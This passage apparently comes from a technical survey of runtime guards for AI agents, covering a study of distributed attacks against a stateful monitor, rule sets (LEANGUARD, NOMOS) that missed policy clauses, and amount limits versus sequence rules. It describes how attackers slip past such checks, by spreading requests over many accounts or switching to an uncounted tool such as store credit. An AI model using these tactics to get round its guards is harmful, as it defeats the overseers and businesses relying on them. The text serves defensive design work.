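Attackers can also spread their work over many accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), six testers made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. The paper's monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but not as activity built up within one conversation. It judges whether requests look harmful rather than enforcing a fixed total, but a cumulative limit would need the same kind of shared record.

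### Rules that nobody wrote

The telecom company's written policy limits how much extra data a customer can receive in total, but LEANGUARD's rules left out this limit, so LEANGUARD couldn't enforce it. An LLM that reviewed the runs flagged some of the calls that LEANGUARD had allowed because of this omission.

NOMOS missed clauses too. Of the 40 violations that remained in the shop tasks, 21 were of two clauses that it had no rule for. One restricts where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself.

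A limit can also cover too few tools. If the host counts only refunds but the agent can also issue store credit, an attacker will ask for store credit. A limit is safer when it applies to an effect, such as money or credit leaving the company, and the host counts every tool call with that effect toward the same total.

Sequence rules require more foresight than limits on amounts. To stop the leak in Adam and colleagues' example, somebody would have had to foresee that copying a file from one project could make it unsafe to publish another. Policies that list the permitted sequences and refuse all others, as Sapien's do, can stop combinations that nobody foresaw, but they also stop legitimate ones that were left off the list. A 400-dollar limit on all outgoing money doesn't require a list of possible frauds, because it caps the loss at 400 dollars whatever sequence of calls the attacker finds.
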